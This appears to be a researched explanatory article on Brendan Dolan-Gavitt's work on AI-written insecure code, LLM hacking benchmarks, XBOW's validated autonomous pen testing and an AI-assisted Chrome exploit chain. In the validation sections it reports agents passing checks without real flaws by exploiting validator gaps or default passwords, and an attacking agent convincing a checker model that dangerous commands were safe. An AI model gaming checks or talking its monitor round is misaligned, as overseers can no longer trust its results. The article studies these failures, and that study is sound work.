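# Brendan Dolan-Gavitt on AI hacking ability and its risks

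## Who Brendan Dolan-Gavitt is and what he works on

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who posts online as moyix, is a software security researcher. He spent ten years on the faculty of New York University (NYU) and now works at XBOW, a company whose AI systems attack customers' software, with their permission, and report the vulnerabilities. Since 2021, much of his public work has been about the security of AI-written code or AI's ability to hack software.

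His first subject was memory forensics, which means working out what a computer was doing from a copy of its working memory, for instance after a break-in. From 2007 to 2010 he was a core contributor to Volatility, a free memory forensics program, according to *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, the slides of his August 2025 talk. Volatility can list the programs that were running when someone took the copy, show the open network connections and rebuild a program's file from memory. His old website, *Brendan Dolan-Gavitt's Research Home Page*, lists a degree in mathematics and computer science from Wesleyan, two years as a security analyst at the MITRE Corporation, a doctorate from Georgia Tech in 2014, a research post at Columbia, and a position at NYU from autumn 2015. He also worked on PANDA, a system that records everything a computer does and replays it exactly so that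 researchers can analyze it. NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, says his aim is to "ease or automate the understanding of large, real-world software systems", and AI agents that probe software for flaws are a fairly natural next step from that work.

His job title varies with the date of the source. An earlier biography on *Brendan Dolan-Gavitt*, the Smashing Security podcast's guest page, describes him as an AI researcher at XBOW, on leave from NYU. His 2025 slides also give his title as "AI Researcher". The later Smashing Security biography calls him a Distinguished Engineer, a senior technical rank, and refers to NYU in the past tense. Neither biography describes him as a founder or the head of the company. *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, an interview by Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that backs XBOW, introduces de Moor as founder and chief executive.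 In it, de Moor says that Nico Waisman joined him in creating the company.

### The vocabulary, in one example

A small online shop might let customers download their invoices through a web address that ends in a file name, such as invoice-1042.pdf. The shop's server looks in its invoices folder and fetches the file with that name. If the programmer forgot that a file name can contain "../", which means "go up one folder", a visitor who types enough of these can request any file on the machine, including the one that holds the passwords.

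That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should not allow. The doctored web address is an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability. The distinction matters because another safeguard may keep an attacker from reaching a real flaw. Security people call the flaw a zero-day while the maker of the shop's software does not know about it or has not yet fixed it.

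The shop's owner might hire someone to attack the site and write up what they find, which is called a penetration test. The software's maker might instead offer a bug bounty, a payment to any stranger who reports a flaw. HackerOne, where XBOW's system reached the top of the US leaderboard, is a platform for bug bounty programmes.

A language model on its own only produces text, so it can output "../../passwords" as an address to try but cannot send the request. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, divides up its work and checks its results. In the invoice case, the harness sends the address the model wrote, returns the server's reply to the model and lets it try again with one more "../". A model that works towards a goal in a loop like this is an AI agent.

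The example is realistic. In the Sequoia Capital interview, de Moor describes a run at an early customer, a large financial institution, in which XBOW's agent found a page for downloading PDF files. The page needed a parameter that the agent did not know, so the agent read some of the site's source code, collected candidates, and tried them until one worked. It then used the page to download a password file.

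### How often Copilot wrote insecure code

The paper that made Dolan-Gavitt known in AI security deals with the same flaw. GitHub Copilot, which came out in June 2021, suggests code while a programmer types. It was trained on public code, some of it poorly written, and it suggests the most likely continuation of the code on the screen, which may not be safe. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) set out to measure how often the suggestions were unsafe. Dolan-Gavitt is the fourth of the paper's five authors.

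They wrote 89 short, unfinished programs. Each stopped at a point where a careless completion would introduce a particular type of weakness, and most of the types came from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each program and threw out those that would not compile, which left 1,689. Then they checked each one for the weakness in question, using GitHub's code scanner, CodeQL, where possible and checking by hand otherwise. They counted a program as vulnerable only if it definitely was, so a program passed if Copilot built a dangerous database query but stopped before using it. By this standard, about 40% of the completed programs were vulnerable.

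The rate of vulnerable code varied widely around the average. On the 54 programs drawn from the top-25 list, half of the C completions and 38% of the Python completions were vulnerable. Copilot did badly on path traversal, the flaw in the invoice shop. It produced vulnerable code in 29 of 48 completions, and its first suggestion was vulnerable in all three scenarios for that flaw.

Another experiment had Copilot complete the same task, a database query that an attacker might hijack, in different surroundings. In the plain version, 6 of 25 completions were vulnerable. When the researchers put a safely written database function higher up in the file, the count fell to 0 of 18, and with an unsafe function there it rose to 17 of 18. A comment saying that someone had fixed this vulnerability raised the count from the plain version's 6 to 12 of 25. Copilot was matching its surroundings, so a project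 that contained sloppy code would get more of it.

The 40% comes from scenarios that each tested Copilot on a known weakness, so it does not show what share of all AI-written code is insecure, though people often quote it that way. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios are artificial, and they did not check whether the code worked. A survey of ordinary code by Schreiber and Tippe, cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), found a lower rate. Of 7,703 GitHub files credited to AI tools, 12.1% had at least one detectable weakness. Python had the highest rate of the languages they looked at.

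Newer models still write insecure code. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier agents 450 programming tasks built around real vulnerabilities, with instructions that never mentioned security. Claude Fable 5 did best, writing code that both worked and withstood the attack in 25.1% of the tasks. That figure is not directly comparable with Copilot's 40%, because the tasks are far larger, lean towards hard cases and require code that works as well as being safe.

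### Language models at hacking competitions

While at NYU, Dolan-Gavitt also studied AI as the attacker. The tests used capture-the-flag competitions, in which organisers hide a secret string, the flag, behind deliberately weak software or a breakable cipher. Submitting the flag solves the challenge, so a computer can do the marking.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges*, tested language models on 26 challenges from the 2023 qualifying round of CSAW, NYU's annual competition. Dolan-Gavitt is one of four authors who contributed equally. Their harness, simple by today's standards, gave the model a Linux machine to run commands on, a tool that turns compiled programs back into a readable form, a way to check a flag and a way to give up. They added the option to give up to save money, because a stuck model would otherwise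 keep rephrasing that it was stuck. The model got ten attempts at each challenge, each lasting at most 30 rounds.

GPT-4 solved 12 of the 26 challenges, GPT-3.5 solved 6, and Mixtral, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, solved 5. GPT-4's 1,319 points would have placed it 135th among the 1,176 human teams. That rank is less impressive than it sounds, since the median team scored 225 points and the top team scored 5,967. GPT-4 solved none of the cryptography challenges. It most often failed by giving up or returning nothing, but in 29% of its failures it submitted a wrong flag.

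A few months later a larger NYU group, again with Dolan-Gavitt as an equal contributor, published a harder test, *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024). The group collected 200 challenges from seven years of the same competition and gave five models five attempts at each. GPT-4, the best overall, solved fewer than 10% of the challenges in every category, and the two open-weight models solved none. GPT-4 scored 300 points on the 2023 qualifying round, down from 1,319 in the earlier paper. Fewer attempts and the randomness of the model's answers may explain part of the drop, but they seem unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. Results from this period evidently depended heavily on the set-up, and neither score is a firm measure of what GPT-4 could do.

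Both papers are now out of date. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, found that AI reliably solves easy and intermediate challenges in cryptography, web hacking and the exploitation of compiled programs. They attribute this to harnesses that let a model use a debugger or a browser and recover from a wrong first guess, and to models that can process a whole challenge at once. The organisers of one beginners' competition had told them that language models were not much help, but an agent the researchers built afterwards solved twenty of the competition's challenges in under ten minutes.

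### What XBOW sells, and his stake in it

Dolan-Gavitt was writing for XBOW by July 2024, the date the company's resource page gives for his article "Breaking Crypto with XBOW". XBOW's product is an automated penetration test. De Moor told Sequoia Capital that a test by human experts typically costs about $18,000, so companies order one or two a year while their software changes all the time. XBOW's agents can test continuously, and de Moor was considering a subscription with extra "attack hours" for customers who want a more thorough search. XBOW runs the system only in the cloud, where it can require customers to prove they own the target.

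De Moor argues that XBOW's kind of automation is "absolutely essential" because AI writes more code with more holes in it, while attackers use AI to find the holes. Dolan-Gavitt's two lines of research bear on those two premises. If people believe that AI hacking is powerful, his employer gains customers and can raise money more easily; it announced a $75 million funding round in June 2025. That financial interest is a reason to be careful with what he has said since joining, but not to doubt the Copilot study, which came out years earlier and criticised a product that de Moor had started at GitHub.

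The job also lets him see what the agents try, how often they fail and what a success takes, which few outsiders can. In October 2026, for example, he explained in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) how XBOW built a full chain against Chrome, a series of exploits that together get through every layer of the browser's protection. Google paid $250,000 for it, so an outside party with no interest in flattering XBOW had looked at the work. Many of his other observations have had no such outside check. His accounts of his own system's failures, several of which appear in his 2025 slides, deserve more trust than his accounts of its successes because they go against the company's interest.

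Dolan-Gavitt's public statements are spread across slides, signed articles, recorded conversations and social media posts. The slides preserve his wording but leave out the spoken argument that connected the points. The signed articles are fuller, but they appear on XBOW's site and are mostly written as "we". Their bylines can also be inconsistent, as one XBOW index credits a November 2024 article on a flaw in the program Scoold to Waisman and Dolan-Gavitt, while another credits Waisman alone. The recorded conversations include an episode of Smashing Security, an episode of "war stories" whose announcement Mellor (2025) reposted, and a webinar with his colleague Alvaro Muñoz that XBOW lists as "200 Zero-Days, Zero False Positives". His social media posts are in his own words but are too short to include much evidence. Some of the talks and recorded conversations are available in writing only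 as summaries by XBOW or the host, so their phrasing may not be his.

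## Why he distrusts AI-generated bug reports, and how he checks them

NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes Dolan-Gavitt's advice "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". He explained his reasons, and what XBOW does instead, in a talk on 7 August 2025 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

### Why most of the alarms are false

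The argument's premises are that almost every piece of code is free of real vulnerabilities and that a language model often misjudges whether code is vulnerable. If both are true, most of the model's alarms will be false, because it examines far more sound code than vulnerable code.

Dolan-Gavitt illustrated this with a medical test. A disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a test for it gives the right result for 99% of people who have it and 99% of people who don't. In a population of a million, 100 people have the disease, and 99 of them test positive. But 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999, also test positive. So only 99 of the 10,098 positive results are right, or about 1%.

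Changing the test shows which improvements would matter:

| Test, for a million people | True positives | False positives | Chance that a positive is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99% of the ill, wrongly flags 1% of the healthy | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| Catches all of the ill, wrongly flags 1% of the healthy | 100 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| Catches 99% of the ill, wrongly flags 0.01% of the healthy | 99 | about 100 | about 50% |

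A model that gets better at spotting flaws therefore produces barely more trustworthy bug reports unless it also gets better at not flagging correct code. Even with a hundredfold cut in false positives, only about half of its reports would be right.

Automation makes this worse, because its main attraction is that an agent can try many times. If each attempt on a flawless program had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 100 attempts would produce at least one about 63% of the time.

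The numbers come from the medical example, though, and the slides give no measured rate for either premise. How rare vulnerabilities are also depends on what one counts, since a neglected web application may well have a flaw somewhere even if hardly any of its functions do. The argument explains why false positives pile up, but it can't be used to predict how many a particular model will produce.

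Dolan-Gavitt said that letting the model run commands to test a suspected bug doesn't settle whether the bug is real either. In his example, an agent concluded that it had stolen a server's password file, but because of a misplaced quotation mark it had read the password file on its own machine.

### Evidence that ordinary code can check

He lets the agent make any claim but requires it to provide evidence, which a validator then tests. The validator is ordinary code, so a persuasive explanation doesn't affect its results.

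The simplest evidence is a canary. In the invoice shop from the previous section, testers would put a file containing a long random string on the server, outside the folders that visitors can reach. If the agent attacks the shop and returns the string, it must have accessed the file, since nobody could guess the string. Testers can also hide canaries in a database, on a web server that only the target's internal network can reach, or in another user's private profile.

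Canaries need the cooperation of whoever runs the target, which XBOW doesn't have in a bug bounty, so there the validator repeats the attack itself. If an agent claims it can insert its own commands into a site's database, XBOW asks it for two requests, one that should make the database pause for a second and one that should make it pause for five, then sends both and times the replies. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in other people's browsers, the validator opens the address in a browser and looks for a sign that the script ran on the right site. Language models suit this arrangement because they can adapt the evidence to an unusual target, such as one that expects its input in an odd encoding.

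XBOW can choose how much evidence its validator requires. If an agent claims it can read any file on a server, the validator could accept a single request that returns the password file. That test is easy to pass, so more false positives get through. The validator could instead require a program that fetches whatever file the validator specifies. This is much harder to fake, but some agents that have found a real vulnerability will fail to write the program, and XBOW will miss the vulnerability.

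Agents also passed the check without finding a flaw. Dolan-Gavitt called them "weird little gremlins" and described three cases, all involving the cross-site scripting validator. Each time, the agent used a gap his team had left in the validator's rules to produce the expected signal. He concluded that canaries work fairly well against this, while fully automatic checks on uncooperative targets are harder to get right. He had been more confident a few weeks earlier, when he wrote in a Hacker News discussion that the user summarity started about XBOW that exploits are "hard evidence that the LLM can't fake", but his slides show that this depends on the validator.

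Research by others supports the distinction. In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) had models write exploits for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java programs. To pass, an exploit had to run without crashing and print a success message. In some runs, it also had to reach a suspicious point in the code that an analysis tool had picked out. Of 338 runs, 116 passed, but only 65 of those reached the place where the vulnerability was. A success message printed by the exploit itself is much weaker evidence than a secret planted by someone else. *SmartPoC* (2025), a study of programs that run on blockchains, had better results when a model wrote the checks and running the code decided the verdict. Experts agreed with over 98% of the vulnerabilities it confirmed. Its design still can't rule out an exploit that passes by changing the program under attack.

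Some reported bugs can't be confirmed this way. Many home storage devices intentionally let their owner read every file, so an agent that retrieves a canary from one is using an intended feature. Business logic, the rules for what a particular application should allow, is harder still to check. A script can confirm that one customer saw another's data, but not whether the company meant that data to be public.

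### Docker Hub and the HackerOne ranking

Validators made it practical for XBOW to attack software in bulk. Dolan-Gavitt's team collected about 25 million listings from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software packages called images. They ranked the listings by how likely each was to be a realistic web application, using download counts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's assessments. They planted canaries in the selected images and attacked each image 100 times for each type of flaw that applied to it. They also had to change the default passwords, because agents otherwise passed the test by using them to log in as the administrator.

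By the time of the talk, the team had reported 174 vulnerabilities, just over half of them cross-site scripting. Twenty-two had received CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and about 650 more findings were still unreported. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest part to automate was tracking down maintainers and sending the reports. Grunwald (2025) also highlighted this difficulty in *Black Hat*, a conference report for the German news site heise. The experiment shows that the method can find many flaws in real software. It doesn't establish a false positive rate, because the slides don't include the number of reports that maintainers rejected.

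The HackerOne results come closer to one, because the companies under attack judge the reports. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the company's system reached first place in the US ranking in 2025 with nearly 1,060 reports. The system found the vulnerabilities automatically, and XBOW's security team reviewed them before submission, as HackerOne's rules on automated tools require.

XBOW wrote that programme owners had confirmed every submission as real, but its own figures don't support this. Companies had fixed 130 of the vulnerabilities and accepted another 303. They marked 208 as duplicates of earlier reports, 209 as "informative", which generally means no action was needed, and 36 as not applicable. Most of the rest were still waiting for a decision. Of the 886 reports with an outcome, 28% were informative or not applicable. This figure overstates the share of false positives, since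 some companies exclude whole categories of real flaws, such as those in another firm's product. Dolan-Gavitt made this point on Hacker News, where a commenter had counted 22 valid reports out of 24 closed for Disney but only 3 out of 43 for AT&T.

Another commenter in that discussion asked how many findings XBOW's staff had rejected before submitting the rest. The announcement doesn't include that number, and without it nobody outside the company can work out how accurate the validators were on their own.

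First place is also weaker evidence of skill than it sounds. One commenter who thought well of XBOW called HackerOne a numbers game in which many programmes pay too little to attract the best people. *milestone announcements by young ai applications startups*, a sceptical LessWrong post, argues that mostly the same freelancers kept topping the leaderboards after XBOW's publicity, many of them using AI. Other AI systems have since done well too. Shinobi, a competitor, says its own system led HackerOne's business leaderboard on 10 August 2026.

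### Can models check themselves yet?

Dolan-Gavitt wrote that models "cannot (yet) be trusted" to validate their own security findings, but he expected his advice to go out of date. He noted in the talk that Google and OpenAI had just won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that checked their own work.

Six months later XBOW was already using models as checkers where ordinary code couldn't do the job, he explained in Day One's podcast *How AI Pen Testing Actually Works (and Where It Breaks)* (2026). The transcript swaps the speakers' names, so his words appear under the host's. An agent testing a property website had found that visitors could look at all the adverts, and reported this as a serious vulnerability that allowed "competitive intelligence gathering at scale". To catch such claims, XBOW now collects information about how the application should work and uses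 a second, sceptical agent to require proof, for example that the data belongs to someone else.

His account of the checks is less clear-cut than the company's. Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, writes in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (2026) that "deterministic logic decides what's real" and claims zero false positives. But the sceptical agent is a language model, and Dolan-Gavitt told the podcast that some of these cases end in a judgement call, which the customer can dispute.

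Bad arguments can also persuade a second model used as a check. At XBOW, one model approves or blocks each command before the attacking agent runs it. When this checker could read the agent's reasoning, the agent was very good at convincing it that dangerous commands were safe, so the team now shows it only the command. In the medical test, two independent checks that each wrongly flag 1% of healthy people would both flag only 0.01% of them, which is the table's bottom row. The gain is smaller when the same bad argument convinces both models, because their errors are not independent.

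Reported results vary widely. PentesterLab (2026) describes a bug-hunting bot whose raw findings were about 80% false. A second agent, told to disprove them, reduced this to around 60%, which means it removed at least five in eight of the false findings. Side Channels' *Something happened a month ago, and the world switched* quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek on a method used by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who has Claude search source code for vulnerabilities and then verifies the results with further runs. Ptacek puts the success rate at "almost 100%" but doesn't say what counted as a success, so the figure is hard to compare with the bot's.

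XBOW's tests of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially released only to selected organisations in April 2026, gave mixed results. In *Mythos for Offensive Security*, Ziegler (2026) found the model extremely strong at auditing source code and good, though less so, at validating exploits. Even on a set of flaws that were all visible in the code, removing access to the running website hurt its results more than removing the code did. It rejected false positives better than many earlier models, but it also rejected some real vulnerabilities because it applied its instructions about evidence too literally, and it tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings.

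Mythos Preview correctly judged whether a command was safe to run against a customer's site 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The small model Haiku 4.5 scored 90.1%, helped by prompts that XBOW had tuned for it. XBOW sells validation, so it has an interest in Ziegler's conclusion that strong models still need it, but Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had a similar experience when it ran Mythos Preview on 50 of its own code repositories. CyberScoop reports that Cloudflare saw real progress on false positives but warned that AI tools' tendency to report speculative flaws is "ruinous" for the people who have to sort through them.

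XBOW's summary of another interview, *War Stories with Brendan Dolan-Gavitt* (summer 2026), suggests that Dolan-Gavitt's position has changed only a little. According to the summary, he considers deterministic validation essential today and discusses where models may eventually replace it.

### What maintainers now receive

The best-documented account from someone who receives such reports comes from Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In a May 2025 post reproduced by Willison (2025), he wrote that curl had never received a valid security report made with AI help. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk reports got so bad that the project closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. Up to that point, his experience matched the base-rate argument's prediction.

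The quality of the reports then improved within weeks. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg says that invented reports have almost disappeared since spring 2026, although every recent report has involved AI to some extent. Reports now often come with a working demonstration of the problem, which is roughly what Dolan-Gavitt had been asking for. Stenberg thinks AI is still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. When someone scanned curl with Mythos in May, the model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, classed another as just a bug, and found that the other three were behaviour already documented.

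A larger batch arrived on 5 November from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for checking open-source projects. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg went through the 45 vulnerabilities it claimed to have found. Five were real, all of low severity, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the suggested fix for the last would have created the flaw the report described. So 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a genuine defect, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the second figure. Curl is also among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and the fewer vulnerabilities are left in it, the larger the share of false alarms any scanner will produce.

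Since 2025, models have become much better at checking whether a problem exists, but they have improved much less at judging whether it matters, which Dolan-Gavitt's validators can't check.

More accurate reports haven't reduced the maintainers' work, either. By mid-2026 curl was receiving more than one security report a day, double the 2025 rate. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could recover. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) says this may have been the project's best decision in a long while. Since 26 October they have handled minor vulnerabilities in public, hoping that outsiders will help with the work. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to use a flaw before users have the fix.

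Maintainers can't ignore the reports, because some of them are serious. In September an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner found a flaw in curl that could, under unusual conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The curl project rated it high severity, its first such rating since 2023, and brought its next release forward by two weeks. But after the November batch, Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part in the scheme if the findings stayed so trivial.

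## How fast he says AI is learning to hack

In 2024, GPT-4 failed every cryptography challenge in the first of Dolan-Gavitt's NYU tests. That July, in *Breaking Crypto with XBOW*, Dolan-Gavitt (2024) wrote that he was shocked to see XBOW's agent decrypt a cookie (data that a website stores in a visitor's browser to recognise them) and get past the site's login. The agent used a padding oracle attack, the hardest attack in the two weeks he used to teach on breaking cryptography.

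Many encryption schemes work on blocks of a fixed size, so the software pads the last block. A vulnerable server gives one error message when the padding is wrong and a different one when decryption fails for another reason. An attacker who sends the server many altered copies of the cookie can work out its contents from the error messages, without the key.

The target was a new practice site of XBOW's own, so the model is unlikely to have seen a solution to it. The attack has been public since Serge Vaudenay introduced it in 2002. The agent therefore applied a known but fiddly technique to a new target, which is a much smaller achievement than inventing one.

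### The 2025 forecast and CyberGym

By 2025, Dolan-Gavitt expected AI to drive more zero-day attacks. In a comment quoted in NYU's *AI agents are getting better at writing code*, he said such attacks were still rare because "very few people" can both find new vulnerabilities and build exploits for them. If a lack of skill limits attackers, a model that supplies the skill should lead to more attacks.

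He was commenting on CyberGym, a test by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. According to NYU, AI systems searched 188 open-source codebases and found 17 new bugs, 15 of them zero-days, but they found only about 2% of all the flaws.

That 2% is easy to misread, because the success rate depends heavily on how much the researchers tell the agent. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version of the study, uses 1,507 vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed. In the main task, an agent gets the old code and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. Agents using GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.4% of the flaws. The rate fell to 3.5% when they had only the code, and rose to 17.1% when they had the description, the location of the crash and the developers' fix as well. The best result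 on the main task was 22%, by GPT-5 with extended reasoning on a sample of 300 flaws.

The conference version also raises the count of zero-days to 34. Agents found nine by accident while trying to trigger an old flaw. The other 25 came from an open-ended search of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 found 7 and GPT-5 found 22, including four that both found. The newer model found about three times as many, which fits Dolan-Gavitt's expectation. But turning an input that crashes a program into an exploit that takes it over usually requires much more work, so the study tested only the first of the two skills he had named.

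Scores on CyberGym rose quickly. A summary page on *CyberGym* lists Anthropic's own results on the main task as 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 83% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5 scored 22%, though the comparison is rough because the test set-ups differ. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and considers the benchmark essentially saturated, meaning that the best models score about as high as its flaws allow.

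### Two verdicts on GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it rated the model's hacking ability as modest in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. GPT-5 did about as well as the older o3 on capture-the-flag challenges and could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without help. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI takes its capture-the-flag challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a collection Dolan-Gavitt helped build.

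A week later, his colleagues de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported very different results in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, after putting GPT-5 into the company's harness. The agent's pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. It needed a median of 17 steps to build an exploit, down from 24, and it broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time. In one run, it found 70% of the vulnerabilities that the previous agent had found, while the previous agent had found only 23% of those the new agent found.

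These figures compare new models with old ones inside XBOW's harness, which the earlier agent also used as it alternated between Claude Sonnet and Gemini models. They therefore don't measure what the harness adds, although the article's title suggests that they do. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3 outside the harness, so both results can be right, and de Moor and Ziegler say they don't dispute OpenAI's. They think GPT-5 gained more from the harness because it could write long, correct sequences of commands that explored a target and acted on what they found.

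OpenAI itself had warned that its scores were probably lower bounds, since better tools around the model could raise them. A weak result in a developer's test therefore doesn't rule out a specialist getting a much stronger one, though XBOW has a commercial interest in stressing this because it sells such tools. GPT-5 fell short of OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity, but within a year the company was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High. Dolan-Gavitt used the largest of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, to attack Chrome.

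### The Chrome full chain

Dolan-Gavitt made his strongest statement about pace in *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, published on 13 October 2026. Before language models, he wrote, a team of four would have needed about six to nine months to build a full exploit chain against Chrome. XBOW's first took two months, and the one Google rewarded took six days, from Sunday 2 August to Friday 7 August. He added that this speed makes it hard even for XBOW to understand how security is changing.

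In Chrome, a malicious web page has to get through two nested barriers before it can harm the computer. The inner barrier is the sandbox for V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript in web pages. This sandbox confines most of the JavaScript's data to a reserved stretch of memory. An attacker who corrupts that memory can change a great deal inside it but can't yet run their own code. The outer barrier belongs to the operating system and encloses the renderer, the process that handles the page. Even an attacker who runs code in the renderer can't freely access files or other programs.

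XBOW's chain joined three flaws:

| Where the flaw was | What it gave the attacker |
|---|---|
| A compiler inside V8 | Control over the memory inside the inner sandbox |
| The decoder for animated WebP images | A single chosen change to memory outside the inner sandbox |
| Crashpad, which handles Chrome's crashes and runs outside the outer sandbox | The ability to run any program on the computer |

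No single flaw was enough, but an attacker who combined the three could take control of a Windows computer when its user opened a web page in Chrome. XBOW demonstrated this with a page that started the Windows calculator, which is why the title includes "Calc". Google confirmed and fixed all three flaws, and XBOW says nobody used them against real users.

Dolan-Gavitt split the job into several searches, which XBOW ran in parallel. Each had a narrower goal, such as corrupting V8's memory or escaping the renderer. The agents read source code, tested hypotheses, wrote demonstrations and developed the stages of the exploit. People chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' results, redirected searches that weren't making progress and decided which pieces to join.

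They also prepared backups and built the stages so that they could replace one without redoing the others. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), Google turned out to already know about a bug in one version of the chain, so XBOW replaced that part, and the rest still worked.

How much of the work humans did matters for any claim about what AI can do, but it is the least documented part. The article describes the division of labour in one sentence and mostly deals with the flaws. Dolan-Gavitt left the day-by-day chronology, and how XBOW organised the agents, for a talk at the Unprompted conference at the end of October.

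### How far the six days can be trusted

Going from six to nine months down to six days would be a speed-up of about 30 to 45 times, while going from two months to six days is about ten times. The second comparison is more solid because XBOW did both pieces of work, whereas the six to nine months is an estimate. Dolan-Gavitt is well placed to estimate this, but he cites no earlier project as support.

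Even the tenfold gain can't all be credited to AI, because the team had practised. The Hacker News reports that XBOW took on the challenge at a January staff meeting, so it finished the winning chain about seven months after it began. That is within the range he gives for a team without language models. AI could still have saved a great deal of work, since XBOW built at least two chains in those months and its staff may have spent only part of their time on them. But the team that needed six days already had a working method, so a newcomer would probably take longer.

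The $40,000 cost is similarly incomplete. XBOW calculated it from its logs of the six days, and it covers only model charges. Adding one researcher's pay for a week wouldn't change the total much, but adding several months of preparation by well-paid specialists would.

Accounts also differ on how many people took part. The more striking version is in XBOW's press release, published in Chinese by 中央社, Taiwan's Central News Agency, as *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026). In it, de Moor says that one researcher with about $40,000 of computing can now build such a chain in six days. Dolan-Gavitt's article refers to "XBOW researchers" who made the choices. Both can be true if he built the chain and colleagues advised him. The Hacker News names him as the one researcher who built the chain with the agents, and Google's release notes credit him with two of the three flaws.

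The $250,000 Google paid XBOW is a poor measure of how hard the exploit was to build. It was the first full-chain reward under rules Google introduced only in April 2026. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* reports that Google paid the same amount a year earlier to a single researcher, known as Micky, for one flaw that let an attacker escape Chrome's sandbox.

Another team's experience suggests that the trend is real, if less dramatic. *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes how three people at the security company Calif, working part-time with Gemini, Claude and Codex, built a Chrome exploit chain from five flaws in about three months. Google paid them $117,000. Calif estimates that a top firm would once have needed six months to a year of full-time work. That is close to Dolan-Gavitt's figure, but both are insiders' guesses.

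| Project | People | Time | How far the attack got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before language models, estimated by Dolan-Gavitt | 4 | 6–9 months | Full chain |
| XBOW's first chain | — | 2 months | Full chain |
| XBOW's awarded chain | 1, according to the company | 6 days | Outside both sandboxes |
| Calif's chain | 3, part-time | 3 months | Chrome's graphics process |

Calif's attack took longer than XBOW's and got less far, ending in the process that handles graphics, which has more privileges than the renderer but is still restricted. But the person who found all the flaws it used had virtually no background in browser research, which bears more directly on Dolan-Gavitt's 2025 forecast than anything XBOW's specialists did. AI supplied expertise that he lacked. When the team could read the browser's memory only as the colours of pixels, Claude provided a known mathematical result that let them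 recover the exact data.

The same project still needed people. Claude could not move the exploit from a test program to the real browser until someone gave it a four-word hint. The team found many of the flaws by choosing which information to show the model, and says its own members were the main source of ideas and checks.

Newer models may need less of this. In July 2026 the security company Hacktron repeated a three-month-old experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in place of Claude Opus 4.6. Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* describes a "huge jump" and reports that the new model completed a renderer exploit after only a few nudges. A renderer exploit doesn't cross the outer sandbox, though, so this was a smaller task than XBOW's.

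### What independent tests measure

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the longest hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or about sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above both trends.

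AISI can't say how far above, because its tests have become too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text the models could process. AISI says this limit makes its results understate the models' ability. AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks. Mythos Preview completed one of these in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. But these networks have no active defenders, and the model starts with access to them.

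This rate supports Dolan-Gavitt's general point that progress is fast, but it doesn't test his comparison. Four people working for six months put in nearly 4,000 hours, more than 300 times the length of AISI's longest task. AISI's models also work alone, whereas his six-day figure measures how quickly skilled people can finish one very large job with AI's help. That time could keep falling through better organisation even if the models didn't improve.

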